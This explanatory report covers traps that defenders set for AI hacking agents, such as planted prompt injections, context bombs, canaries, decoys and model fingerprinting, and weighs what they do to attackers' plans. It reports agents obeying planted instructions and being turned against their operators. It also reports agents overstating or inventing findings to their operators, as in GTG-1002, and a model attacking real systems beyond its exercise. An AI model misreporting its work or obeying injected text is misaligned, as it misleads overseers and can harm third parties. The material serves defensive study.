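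Sysdig planted a file in a vulnerable container with an instruction for any language model that read it to include a hidden marker in its output. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, every AI-driven operator that Sysdig profiled exploiting the Marimo flaw repeated the marker. One intruder opened the file twice but never repeated the marker. Sysdig concluded that this intruder was a person, who had also spent about four hours writing and debugging tools by hand.

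This is the best evidence that real attacking agents obey planted instructions. But obeying this one had no downside for the agents, and the article doesn't give the number of operators. The perfect record may also be partly circular if Sysdig used the marker to help decide which operators were AI-driven.

ARTEX obeyed none of the prompts that NebuSec planted for it. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, therefore overstates the case when she says in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* that "AI can't help but follow instructions."

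Speed alone is poor evidence of AI, because the human intruder's finished script moved from the marimo server to a second machine in eight seconds. Quick recovery from an unexpected error is more convincing. Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* describes an intruder that diagnosed a failed login, rewrote its own code and got in 31 seconds later. The intruder, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, also left plain-English explanations of its decisions in the code. Sysdig identified the agent from its behaviour and didn't need it to obey a planted prompt.

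### Other sightings, and cases that only look similar

Symantec's honeypot imitated an AI model left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that operators trying to run their agent at someone else's expense sent the honeypot their entire working prompt, expecting a model to carry it out. The prompt allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and came with about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning, stealing databases and controlling hijacked computers.

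Most of the more than 127,000 requests the honeypot recorded were searches for open models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files. An ordinary script can do all of these, so the total doesn't show how many AI intruders there were. In a similar case, Amazon used decoys to collect the memories of ARTEX agents. These were real agents that revealed themselves by looking for a model to use.

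The evidence from a web honeypot built with Beelzebub, an open-source tool, is weaker. daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild using reverse prompt injection* summarises a researcher's account of 58 requests over 19 minutes. The visitor switched between tools, extracted fake passwords from page comments and changed approach partway through. An agent could well have done this, but a person with a few scripts could have done it too. The requests also came through an exit point of Tor, an anonymity network whose users share addresses, so they may not all have come from one visitor.

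Some reports with similar headlines don't describe traps catching AI intruders outside the laboratory. Sekoia's report is about an attack on AI. Its decoy server for Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, caught an intruder who stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 runs, usually within five minutes, but Tracebit launched those runs itself. NebuSec's takeovers of ARTEX were also laboratory tests.

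### Drosera: asking agents to register

A gentler trap could add to these sightings. *Let's Build Together* (Trent, 2026) presented Drosera, an open-source honeypot for websites. Each page contains a notice, hidden from people, that asks automated visitors to register. A visitor registers by requesting an address that contains a signed ticket unique to it and stating its purpose in one sentence. Drosera then leads it into an endless maze of generated pages. The software rejects any notice written to override an agent's instructions, extract its secrets or make it run code.

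Drosera keeps three separate scores instead of a single measure of suspicion. Rapid, regular requests can show that a visitor is automated, but they never count as evidence of a language model. To count as evidence of a language model, the visitor's behavior must either identify it as an AI agent or show that it understood the notice.

A returned ticket may be weaker evidence of understanding than Trent suggests when he calls it close to proof, because a crawler that requests everything resembling an address might return the ticket without understanding the notice. A sensible statement of purpose would be better evidence. Registration still doesn't show hostile intent, since a well-behaved shopping assistant would probably register, while an agent ordered to stay quiet might not. Trent acknowledges that Drosera cannot detect an agent that reads the notice and does nothing, and that he had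 no dataset of real agent traffic for tuning it.

### How *Say Shibboleth* identifies the model

A defender who detects an agent still does not know which model and harness it uses. Investigators have sometimes learned this from an operator's mistake. In one campaign, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found the names of DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent in files the attacker had accidentally exposed. *Say Shibboleth* tries to identify the model and harness from what the agent sends to its target.

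The researchers call each point where an agent must supply some input a gate. A gate $g$ is useful if different configurations, meaning combinations of model and harness, respond to it differently:

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\big[\mathrm{TV}(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'}))\big]$$

Here $g(A_c)$ is the probability distribution of the inputs that an agent with configuration $c$ might supply. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if two configurations behave identically and 1 if their inputs never overlap. $\delta$ is the average TV over pairs of different configurations. A login page where every agent tries the password "admin" would score close to 0. A form that requires a paragraph of explanation would score higher, because models write differently.

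The simplest gate requires an agent to give its model's name as a routine part of connecting to a service. Agents often give a false name first, usually an older model's. Thirteen of the 15 models gave their name as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point. The researchers therefore ignore any name on a list of common false ones and accept the first plausible name that remains. This raised the share of correctly identified runs from 76% to 89%.

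Another gate is the written record that an agent must submit to get credentials. A program counts short sequences of letters in the text and finds the known model with the most similar pattern. The researchers tested both methods on two fake services, one offering tools to agents and the other handling messages between them:

| Evidence used | Tool service | Message service |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% |
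| Writing style | 45% | 54% |
| Both | 91% | 92% |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so writing style is informative. But most of the combined accuracy comes from agents that give their own names. When the researchers told agents running on six models to lie about their names, they gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. The accuracy of using writing style alone fell only from 81% to 77%.

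The researchers propose ignoring any declared name for which they have no writing sample. Doing so restored accuracy to 79%, but all three false names in the test belonged to models outside their collection of samples. An operator who falsely declared the name of a model in the collection would defeat this fix.

### How the traps identify the harness

A defender can identify a harness by how it handles the target's replies. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens some passwords and keys before the model sees them. If the agent later tries to log in with the shortened version, the defender knows that something rewrote it. The trap offers three credentials in different formats. Hermes Agent and another harness, OpenClaw, each shorten a different pair of them, while OpenCode and Claude Code leave all three unchanged.

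The same trap leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure how long the harness waits before timing out, and checks whether the harness runs several commands at once or one after another. Together, these tests correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result could partly reflect the model.

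A small public deployment has recorded some real attacks. The trap identified one intruder as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the laboratory tests. The researchers describe such findings as sparse and give no total. They also can't inspect an agent attacking over the internet to check whether the trap identified it correctly.

### What could a defender do with the answer?

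A defender could choose a payload to suit the attacking model, although *Say Shibboleth* doesn't test this. Tracebit's July context bombs used different subjects for American and Chinese models. Suppose attackers are evenly split between the two groups, and each payload stops its own group 90% of the time and never affects the other. A defender who chose a payload at random would stop 45% of attacks, while one who identified the attacker's group correctly 90% of the time would stop 81%.

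But if the two texts didn't interfere with each other, a defender who planted both could stop 90% without identifying anyone. Identification is more useful when the wrong payload would expose the trap. For example, Claude models recognized AgentTrap's request for a key as a trap, so a defender who knew that Claude was attacking could omit the request to keep the decoy believable. The defender may have time to do this, since in one logged run Kimi K3 named itself within about ten seconds and wrote five texts within about a minute.

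Identifying the model and harness helps much less in naming the operator, because many people use the same ones. Suppose a defender starts with a 0.1% chance that two attacks have the same operator, and that this operator would never change tools. If both attacks use a model and harness found in 20% of all attacks, the chance rises to only about 0.5%. If that combination were found in just 0.1% of attacks, the chance would rise to about 50%. An unusual, home-made harness is therefore a much better clue than a popular model.

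The model may not belong to the operator. The agent that Symantec captured was meant to run on hijacked models, so its writing style could change with each new victim. A defender who identifies a commercial model at least knows which company to ask for help, but anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

### Official guidance and trials

Governments have begun to recommend decoys, mainly for detection. On 16 September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on deploying them. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) describes it as the agency's first on the subject. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the guidance is voluntary and favours canaries inside an organisation's own network over public honeypots, which are more complex to run. Its worked example is a canary file on a shared drive.

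ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and cyber deception tactics as the key to combating hackers* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran deception trials with 121 organisations. The centre thinks such tools could be very effective but warns of serious risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists the centre's targets for a national pilot as at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 inside private networks, 200,000 in cloud systems and two million canaries. A network of that size could eventually provide much better field data, but the targets don't measure how many AI intruders the decoys catch.

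Few companies are under pressure to use deception. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser writes that he has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require it.

### The missing case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a planted instruction sending an attacker's agent after the wrong target, trapping it in a tarpit or turning it against its operator in a real operation. There also seems to be no documented case of a context bomb stopping a criminal's agent. Sysdig's marker comes closest, because real agents obeyed it, but it was designed to reveal them, not to change the course of the attack.

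A successful diversion would be hard for a defender to recognise. If an agent's requests stop after it reads a planted text, the text may have worked, or the operator may have run out of money, lost access to the model or found an easier target. Laboratory researchers can read the agent's logs and repeat the attack without the trap, but a defender on the internet usually has only the server's record of one visit.

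Companies may also have seen diversions that they haven't reported. Publishing the details of a working trap would help other operators recognise it.

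## Does deception make an agent less predictable to its operator?

Deception can make an attacking agent less predictable to its operator even while the agent behaves more regularly. Predictability here means how well the operator can forecast what the agent will do and with what result. If an agent walks into the same trap on every run, the defender who set it can easily forecast what the agent will do, but the operator, who doesn't know about the trap, keeps expecting a break-in.

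### Four effects on the operator

Deception can disrupt an operator's plans in four ways. The outcome can differ from the forecast, outcomes can vary more between targets, the agent's reports can become false, and the agent can act outside its assigned target. These effects can occur separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Mantis, Tracebit's context bombs and AgentSnare all made agents fail at attacks they had often completed on undefended systems. But none of these experiments collected forecasts from operators, so they don't directly show that the failures would surprise an operator. That conclusion assumes the operator expects the agent to do as well as it did without a trap. The assumption is reasonable if the operator has tested the agent only on ordinary machines, but less reasonable if the operator knows that such traps exist.

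The greater variation across targets is also an inference. To measure it, researchers would have to send one agent to many targets, with traps on some, and compare the spread of results with the spread on the same targets without traps. Xie and colleagues came fairly close by mixing real machines with honeypots, but they ran each method only three times.

Researchers have measured false reports more directly. Most of the agents' claims of success against AgentSnare relied on evidence from the decoy, and ARTEX sometimes reported the Gingerbread House's planted secrets as genuine. These results still need to be compared with the same agents' results on undefended targets, because agents also report false findings when nobody is deceiving them.

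In laboratory tests, agents have also acted outside their assigned targets, mostly against their own operators. Mantis made agents open a connection from the operator's machine, and AgentTrap made them search that machine for a key. In a single run, Joensen got ARTEX to prepare an attack on itself.

The experiments don't show how often a trap would send an agent after an uninvolved third party, but one incident shows that a false belief about its surroundings can lead an agent to do this. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* discusses a hacking exercise in which Claude went after real systems after being wrongly told that it had no internet access. The people running the exercise supplied the false information, so the case doesn't show how well a defender could produce the same mistake.

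### An illustration with three sets of targets

Entropy is a standard measure of how much outcomes vary. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

An outcome that never changes has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For illustration, the table below treats Mantis's run counts for PentestGPTAuto with GPT-4o as exact probabilities, except in the last row, which is hypothetical.

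| Targets | Agent takes the flag | Agent fails | Defender hijacks the agent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traps | 28 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.35 bits |
| A trap on every target | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 bits |
| A trap on half the targets, and the operator can't tell which | 14 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 1.18 bits |

When every target has a trap, the agent behaves the same way every time, but an operator who expects it to take the flag is always wrong. Entropy doesn't capture this error because it measures how much outcomes vary, regardless of what anyone expected.

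Surprisal measures the error in the operator's forecast. If the operator gave an outcome a probability of $f$, its surprisal is $-\log_2 f$. For an operator who forecast a 1% chance of a hijack, each hijack would have a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, even though the outcome is the same every time. The surprisal would fall to zero once the operator noticed the pattern and corrected the forecast.

Experience helps less when only half the targets have traps. The operator can learn that half of all attacks end in a hijack without learning which targets to avoid. The entropy then has two parts:

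$$H = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.35) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) \approx 1.18$$

One full bit of the operator's uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the next target has a trap. The rest comes from not knowing whether the agent will succeed on a target without one. In this example, a defender who knows that a particular machine has the trap has no uncertainty about what the agent will do there. The trap therefore makes the agent more predictable to the defender and less predictable to the operator.

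Traps don't have to be this common to have an effect. If a share $q$ of targets have the trap, the operator's entropy is

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)+0.35(1-q)$$

With traps on only 10% of targets, this comes to about 0.79 bits, more than twice the original figure.

### Do traps really make agents more regular?

The run counts alone can't establish that Mantis made the agent more regular. Even 30 hijacks in 30 runs are compatible with a true hijack rate of about 90%. At that rate, the entropy would be about 0.45 bits, slightly higher than without the trap.

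Attack lengths are better evidence. Pasquini and colleagues found that without a defence, the average number of rounds PentestGPTAuto with GPT-4o needed to capture the flag varied widely across the three machines. With the FTP decoy and counterattack, the average was the same on all three. HackingBuddyGPT's averages went from 20.3, 6.4 and 5.1 rounds to 4.1 on every machine. The machines had different weaknesses, but the agents attacked the decoy, which was the same on each.

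Whether a trap makes outcomes more regular depends on how reliably it works. The next table uses the success rates from four experiments to calculate the entropy of a simple question, whether the attack succeeded:

| Trap | Entropy without the trap | Entropy with the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis, FTP decoy with counterattack | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |
| Context bomb, administrator access | 0.99 bits | 0.29 bits |
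| AgentSnare | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| AgentTrap, adaptive version | 0.25 bits | 0.74 bits |

The three strong traps made failure nearly certain. Attacks almost always succeeded without AgentTrap, and it stopped only some of them, so it made outcomes more varied. An unreliable trap can add uncertainty even on a single target. But the last three rows pool several models, so part of the variation comes from differences between agents.

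### The same model in a different harness

Those differences are too large for an operator to safely apply the results of one test to another setup. Against the adaptive version of AgentTrap, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost its key in all three runs in CAI and PentestAgent, but never in Strix, pentest-ai or PentAGI. Three runs per harness is very few, but if the harness made no difference, a split this clean would happen about 0.2% of the time. In Strix, the key was safe because the model can't reach it.

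Cordeiro and colleagues provide a larger comparison. The table shows how often each model identified the Cowrie honeypot in three harnesses, without hints about known honeypots:

| Model | Rouxii | PentestGPT | HackingBuddyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 1 of 66 |
| Qwen3.6 | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 24 of 66 |

Gemma was the best of the three in Rouxii and the worst in HackingBuddyGPT. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because the agents had different tasks and the table counts a missing verdict as a failure. But an operator who switches harnesses changes all of this at once. The harness determines which probes the model can run and how much of the results it receives, so a model that seems wary of deception in one harness may seem gullible in another.

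Some operators may not know which model they are using. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude and secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Other attackers switched to a victim's AI keys during an intrusion. An operator who relies on resold access or stolen keys can't be sure that earlier tests still apply.

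### Why the operator may not notice

An operator can correct a forecast only after noticing that something went wrong, and some traps are much more visible than others:

| Trap | What the agent does | What the operator is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Context bomb | Refuses to continue | An error message and the end of the run |
| Tarpit | Keeps searching | A long run and a growing bill |
| Planted instruction | Runs the defender's file | A normal login, then an unexplained download |
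| False data | Collects worthless files | A report of success |

A context bomb can ruin an attack, but the operator can easily tell that the attack has stopped and can then change models or skip the target. With a decoy full of false data, the operator may never have a reason to investigate.

Mantis hides its instruction from anyone watching the terminal, so the download is the only visible clue. That clue is weak because downloading files is common during a break-in. To find the instruction in the harness's record, the operator would have to read the raw text of the reply that contains it.

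An operator can't realistically read every reply at the speed of these attacks. In one campaign, Anthropic recorded peaks of several operations per second. At two per second, an hour of work would produce 7,200 replies, which would take ten hours to read at five seconds each. The operator could search the record automatically for hidden text, but that wouldn't find a false database entry that looks like all the others.

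PentestGPT reported invented findings about honeypots it had failed to communicate with. Such findings remove another warning sign, because the operator doesn't see that a result is missing. Checking the target's replies for traps wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the honeypots' designers hadn't planted the findings.

### GTG-1002 and the trouble with agents' reports

The best-known evidence that operators can't trust their agents' reports comes from a real espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as exploiting a weakness,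 using stolen passwords to reach other systems, and deciding which data to take.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its claimed results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

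The company attributes these errors to hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements, and doesn't mention any decoys. GTG-1002 is therefore evidence that agents' reports can be unreliable without deception, but we can't infer from it how much worse a decoy would make them. An operator who is used to hallucinations might also misdiagnose a trap. A password that fails could be hallucinated, expired or a canary, and the operator may not consider the last possibility.

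*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed Anthropic's claim that the attack was unprecedented in its automation, and Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* concludes that the attack "wasn't quite autonomous". Anthropic's admission about false findings is easier to believe than its claim about autonomy, because the admission reflects badly on its model. But the company gives no error rate, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

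By 2026, some operators had built checks into their systems. Anthropic describes three examples:

- GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had findings retested for working access before they went into a report.
- GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, used sub-agents to vet findings from different AI models.
- GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, instructed its agents to require evidence when looking for weaknesses in software.

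These checks should catch many hallucinations, but they are much less useful against a good decoy. A fake server may let the agent in every time, so retesting confirms that the access works. An agent that requires evidence will find plenty that the defender planted. Asking a second model helps when the two models make independent mistakes, but a planted file gives both the same false evidence.

Retesting can make the operator's position worse. Operators normally check a stolen password by using it, but if the password is a canary, using it alerts the defender. To detect a convincing decoy safely, an operator would need information the defender doesn't control, such as a genuine customer record obtained elsewhere to compare with the stolen database.

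### Does deception force a human back into the loop?

Pasquini and colleagues argue that deception often makes an agent less predictable to its operator. They accept that attackers who know about Mantis can tell their agents to avoid its decoys or filter out its standard phrases, but they expect operators to still need people to guide the agents and keep them out of traps. They say this "added unpredictability" would raise the cost of attacks and make them harder to automate on a large scale.

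The Mantis experiment did not test this prediction, because it had no human supervisors and counted only model fees, not labour, in the cost of the tarpit. Whether the prediction holds depends on what the human has to check.

GTG-1002 already had people in the loop, but their work took little time. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the database theft example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes. If an agent works for two and a half hours and needs six minutes of review, one person could supervise about 25 agents at once, so this kind of oversight does little to prevent large-scale attacks.

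But those reviewers worked from the agent's findings and recommendations, which deception can falsify. To take invented numbers, suppose the same run produces 100 important replies from the target, and a person has to spend one minute checking each for signs of a trap. The review would take 100 minutes, so one person could supervise only one or two agents. Pasquini and colleagues' argument depends on this kind of review, because deception adds a lot of work for the operator when someone has to examine the evidence behind the agent's report.

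This is hard to test against current practice. Anthropic found that operators in its recent cases mostly set targets and reviewed stolen data. That could mean that operators don't need to supervise their agents more closely, or only that few of their targets have had good traps so far. Anthropic also found that operators very often didn't understand the individual systems they were attacking, so many would have to learn about a target before they could judge whether it was fake.

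### Warnings and isolation

An operator has several alternatives to checking everything by hand. The one with the least overhead is a warning in the agent's prompt, which adds a few hundred tokens to each request and almost no time. But general warnings have had mixed results, and the one in CAI's prompt didn't stop CAI from revealing its key to AgentTrap.

Specific knowledge works much better against familiar traps. On the web page of the Conpot honeypot, Cordeiro and colleagues found that without hints, Gemma identified the deception in 0 of 72 cases, Qwen in 24 and DeepSeek in 58. With hints, Gemma and Qwen identified it in all 72 and DeepSeek in 71. The hints made the models behave so similarly that an operator could have switched between them with little effect on the result.

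In the earlier illustration, the operator had one bit of uncertainty about whether a target contained a trap. If we apply Rouxii's results for the Cowrie honeypot and the real SSH server to that case, the agent's verdict would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.65 bits without hints and about 0.10 bits with them. The hints bring a large improvement for very little time, but only for honeypots whose giveaways the operator already knows. The agent may also avoid more real targets, so the operator gets more reliable results from a shorter list.

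Isolation protects better against traps that nobody has seen before. It limits the worst outcome, because an operator whose agent has no access to valuable keys or other campaigns can tolerate a hijack that would otherwise be a disaster. Starting a fresh sandbox usually takes seconds, and running in one need not slow the agent much. Isolation doesn't help the operator forecast whether an attack will succeed, however, because the agent can still spend hours in a decoy or come back with false data.

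### Approval and rehearsal

An attack takes longer if a person must approve risky steps. If the agent had to wait during the reviews in Anthropic's two examples, the attack would take between 1% and 17% longer, assuming the reviewer is available immediately. An agent that reaches an approval step while its operator is asleep may wait for hours.

Even a short wait helps the defender. If an agent touched one of Tracebit's canaries and then waited ten minutes for approval, the defender would have about 18 minutes to respond instead of the usual eight or so.

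Approval works only if the operator knows which steps are risky. Mantis instructs the agent to download and run a file, which hacking agents do all the time. Requiring approval for every download slows the attack, but exempting downloads lets Mantis's file through without review. The reviewer also tends to see the agent's own explanation, which will be convincing if the agent has been misled into concluding that it has nearly broken in. Having another model approve the steps would be faster, but it might be misled by the same false evidence.

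An operator can also rehearse by running the agent against traps before using it on a real target. This adds no time to the attack itself, but it takes a lot of preparation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hijack when the true rate is 5%, an operator needs 59 runs:

$$1-0.95^{59}\approx 0.95$$

At half an hour each, 59 runs would take about 30 hours of agent time, though they can run in parallel. The operator would have to repeat them for each trap and each combination of model and harness. Nine traps, three models and two harnesses would require 3,186 runs, and any major update to a model or harness could make the results out of date.

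Operators already rehearse against defences when they develop exploits. Anthropic reports that GTG-10007's agents tested their code on laboratory copies of security products until it worked. Rehearsing against deception is harder because the defender can change the trap. An operator can practise on Mantis, which is open-source, and on the context bombs Tracebit has published, but not on a decoy that a company has designed for its own network.

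Rehearsal also solves only part of the problem in the illustration. The operator can learn from it that a particular trap hijacks the agent every time, and can then correct the forecast for a target known to have that trap. But the operator still won't know which targets have the trap unless the agent also learns to recognise it.

Together, these replies weaken the argument that deception will force people back into routine supervision. Specific hints and a good sandbox barely slow an attack, and they deal with many known honeypots and most attempts to take over the operator's machine. They don't deal with new decoys and convincing false data, which are the cases where a person is most likely to be needed and where checking takes the longest.

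### Which operators have the most to lose?

An operator who attacks many targets can tolerate much uncertainty about each one. Suppose a criminal sends the agent from the illustration to 1,000 independent targets and knows that half have traps. The agent would take about 467 flags on average, and the total would fall within about 32 of that number 95% of the time. The criminal can plan around the total without knowing which attacks will succeed.

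This works only if failures do little harm. The same campaign would also lead to about 500 hijacks, and a single one could expose an operator who hasn't isolated the agent.

A spy agency that wants documents from one particular ministry can't make up for failing there by succeeding against other targets. It also has more reason to avoid being noticed than an attacker who goes after many targets. Cisco Talos' *AI-powered honeypots turning the tables on malicious AI agents* argues that attackers who use AI agents trade stealth for capability, which gives defenders more to observe. Extra probes to check whether a server is real would make the agent even more visible.

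State-linked groups have nevertheless given their agents a great deal of freedom. One group in Anthropic's 2026 report, GTG-20006, is consistent with public reporting on the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Its agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that moving from mostly deterministic tools to agents leaves critical decisions to the AI and raises questions of accountability. Those questions would be especially serious if a trap diverted a state's agent to a hospital or a network in a neutral country, although no published experiment has tested such a diversion.

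False data may be a more likely problem for a spy agency. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, and people reviewed the results only when they approved what to take. GTG-10007 automatically summarised and scored material its agents had collected from websites, then delivered the results in the style of intelligence reports. If a system like this processed files from a decoy, a planted document could reach an analyst as a short summary with a high score. The analyst would have no access to the suspicious details of the server the document came from, and might act on the summary long after the intrusion ended.
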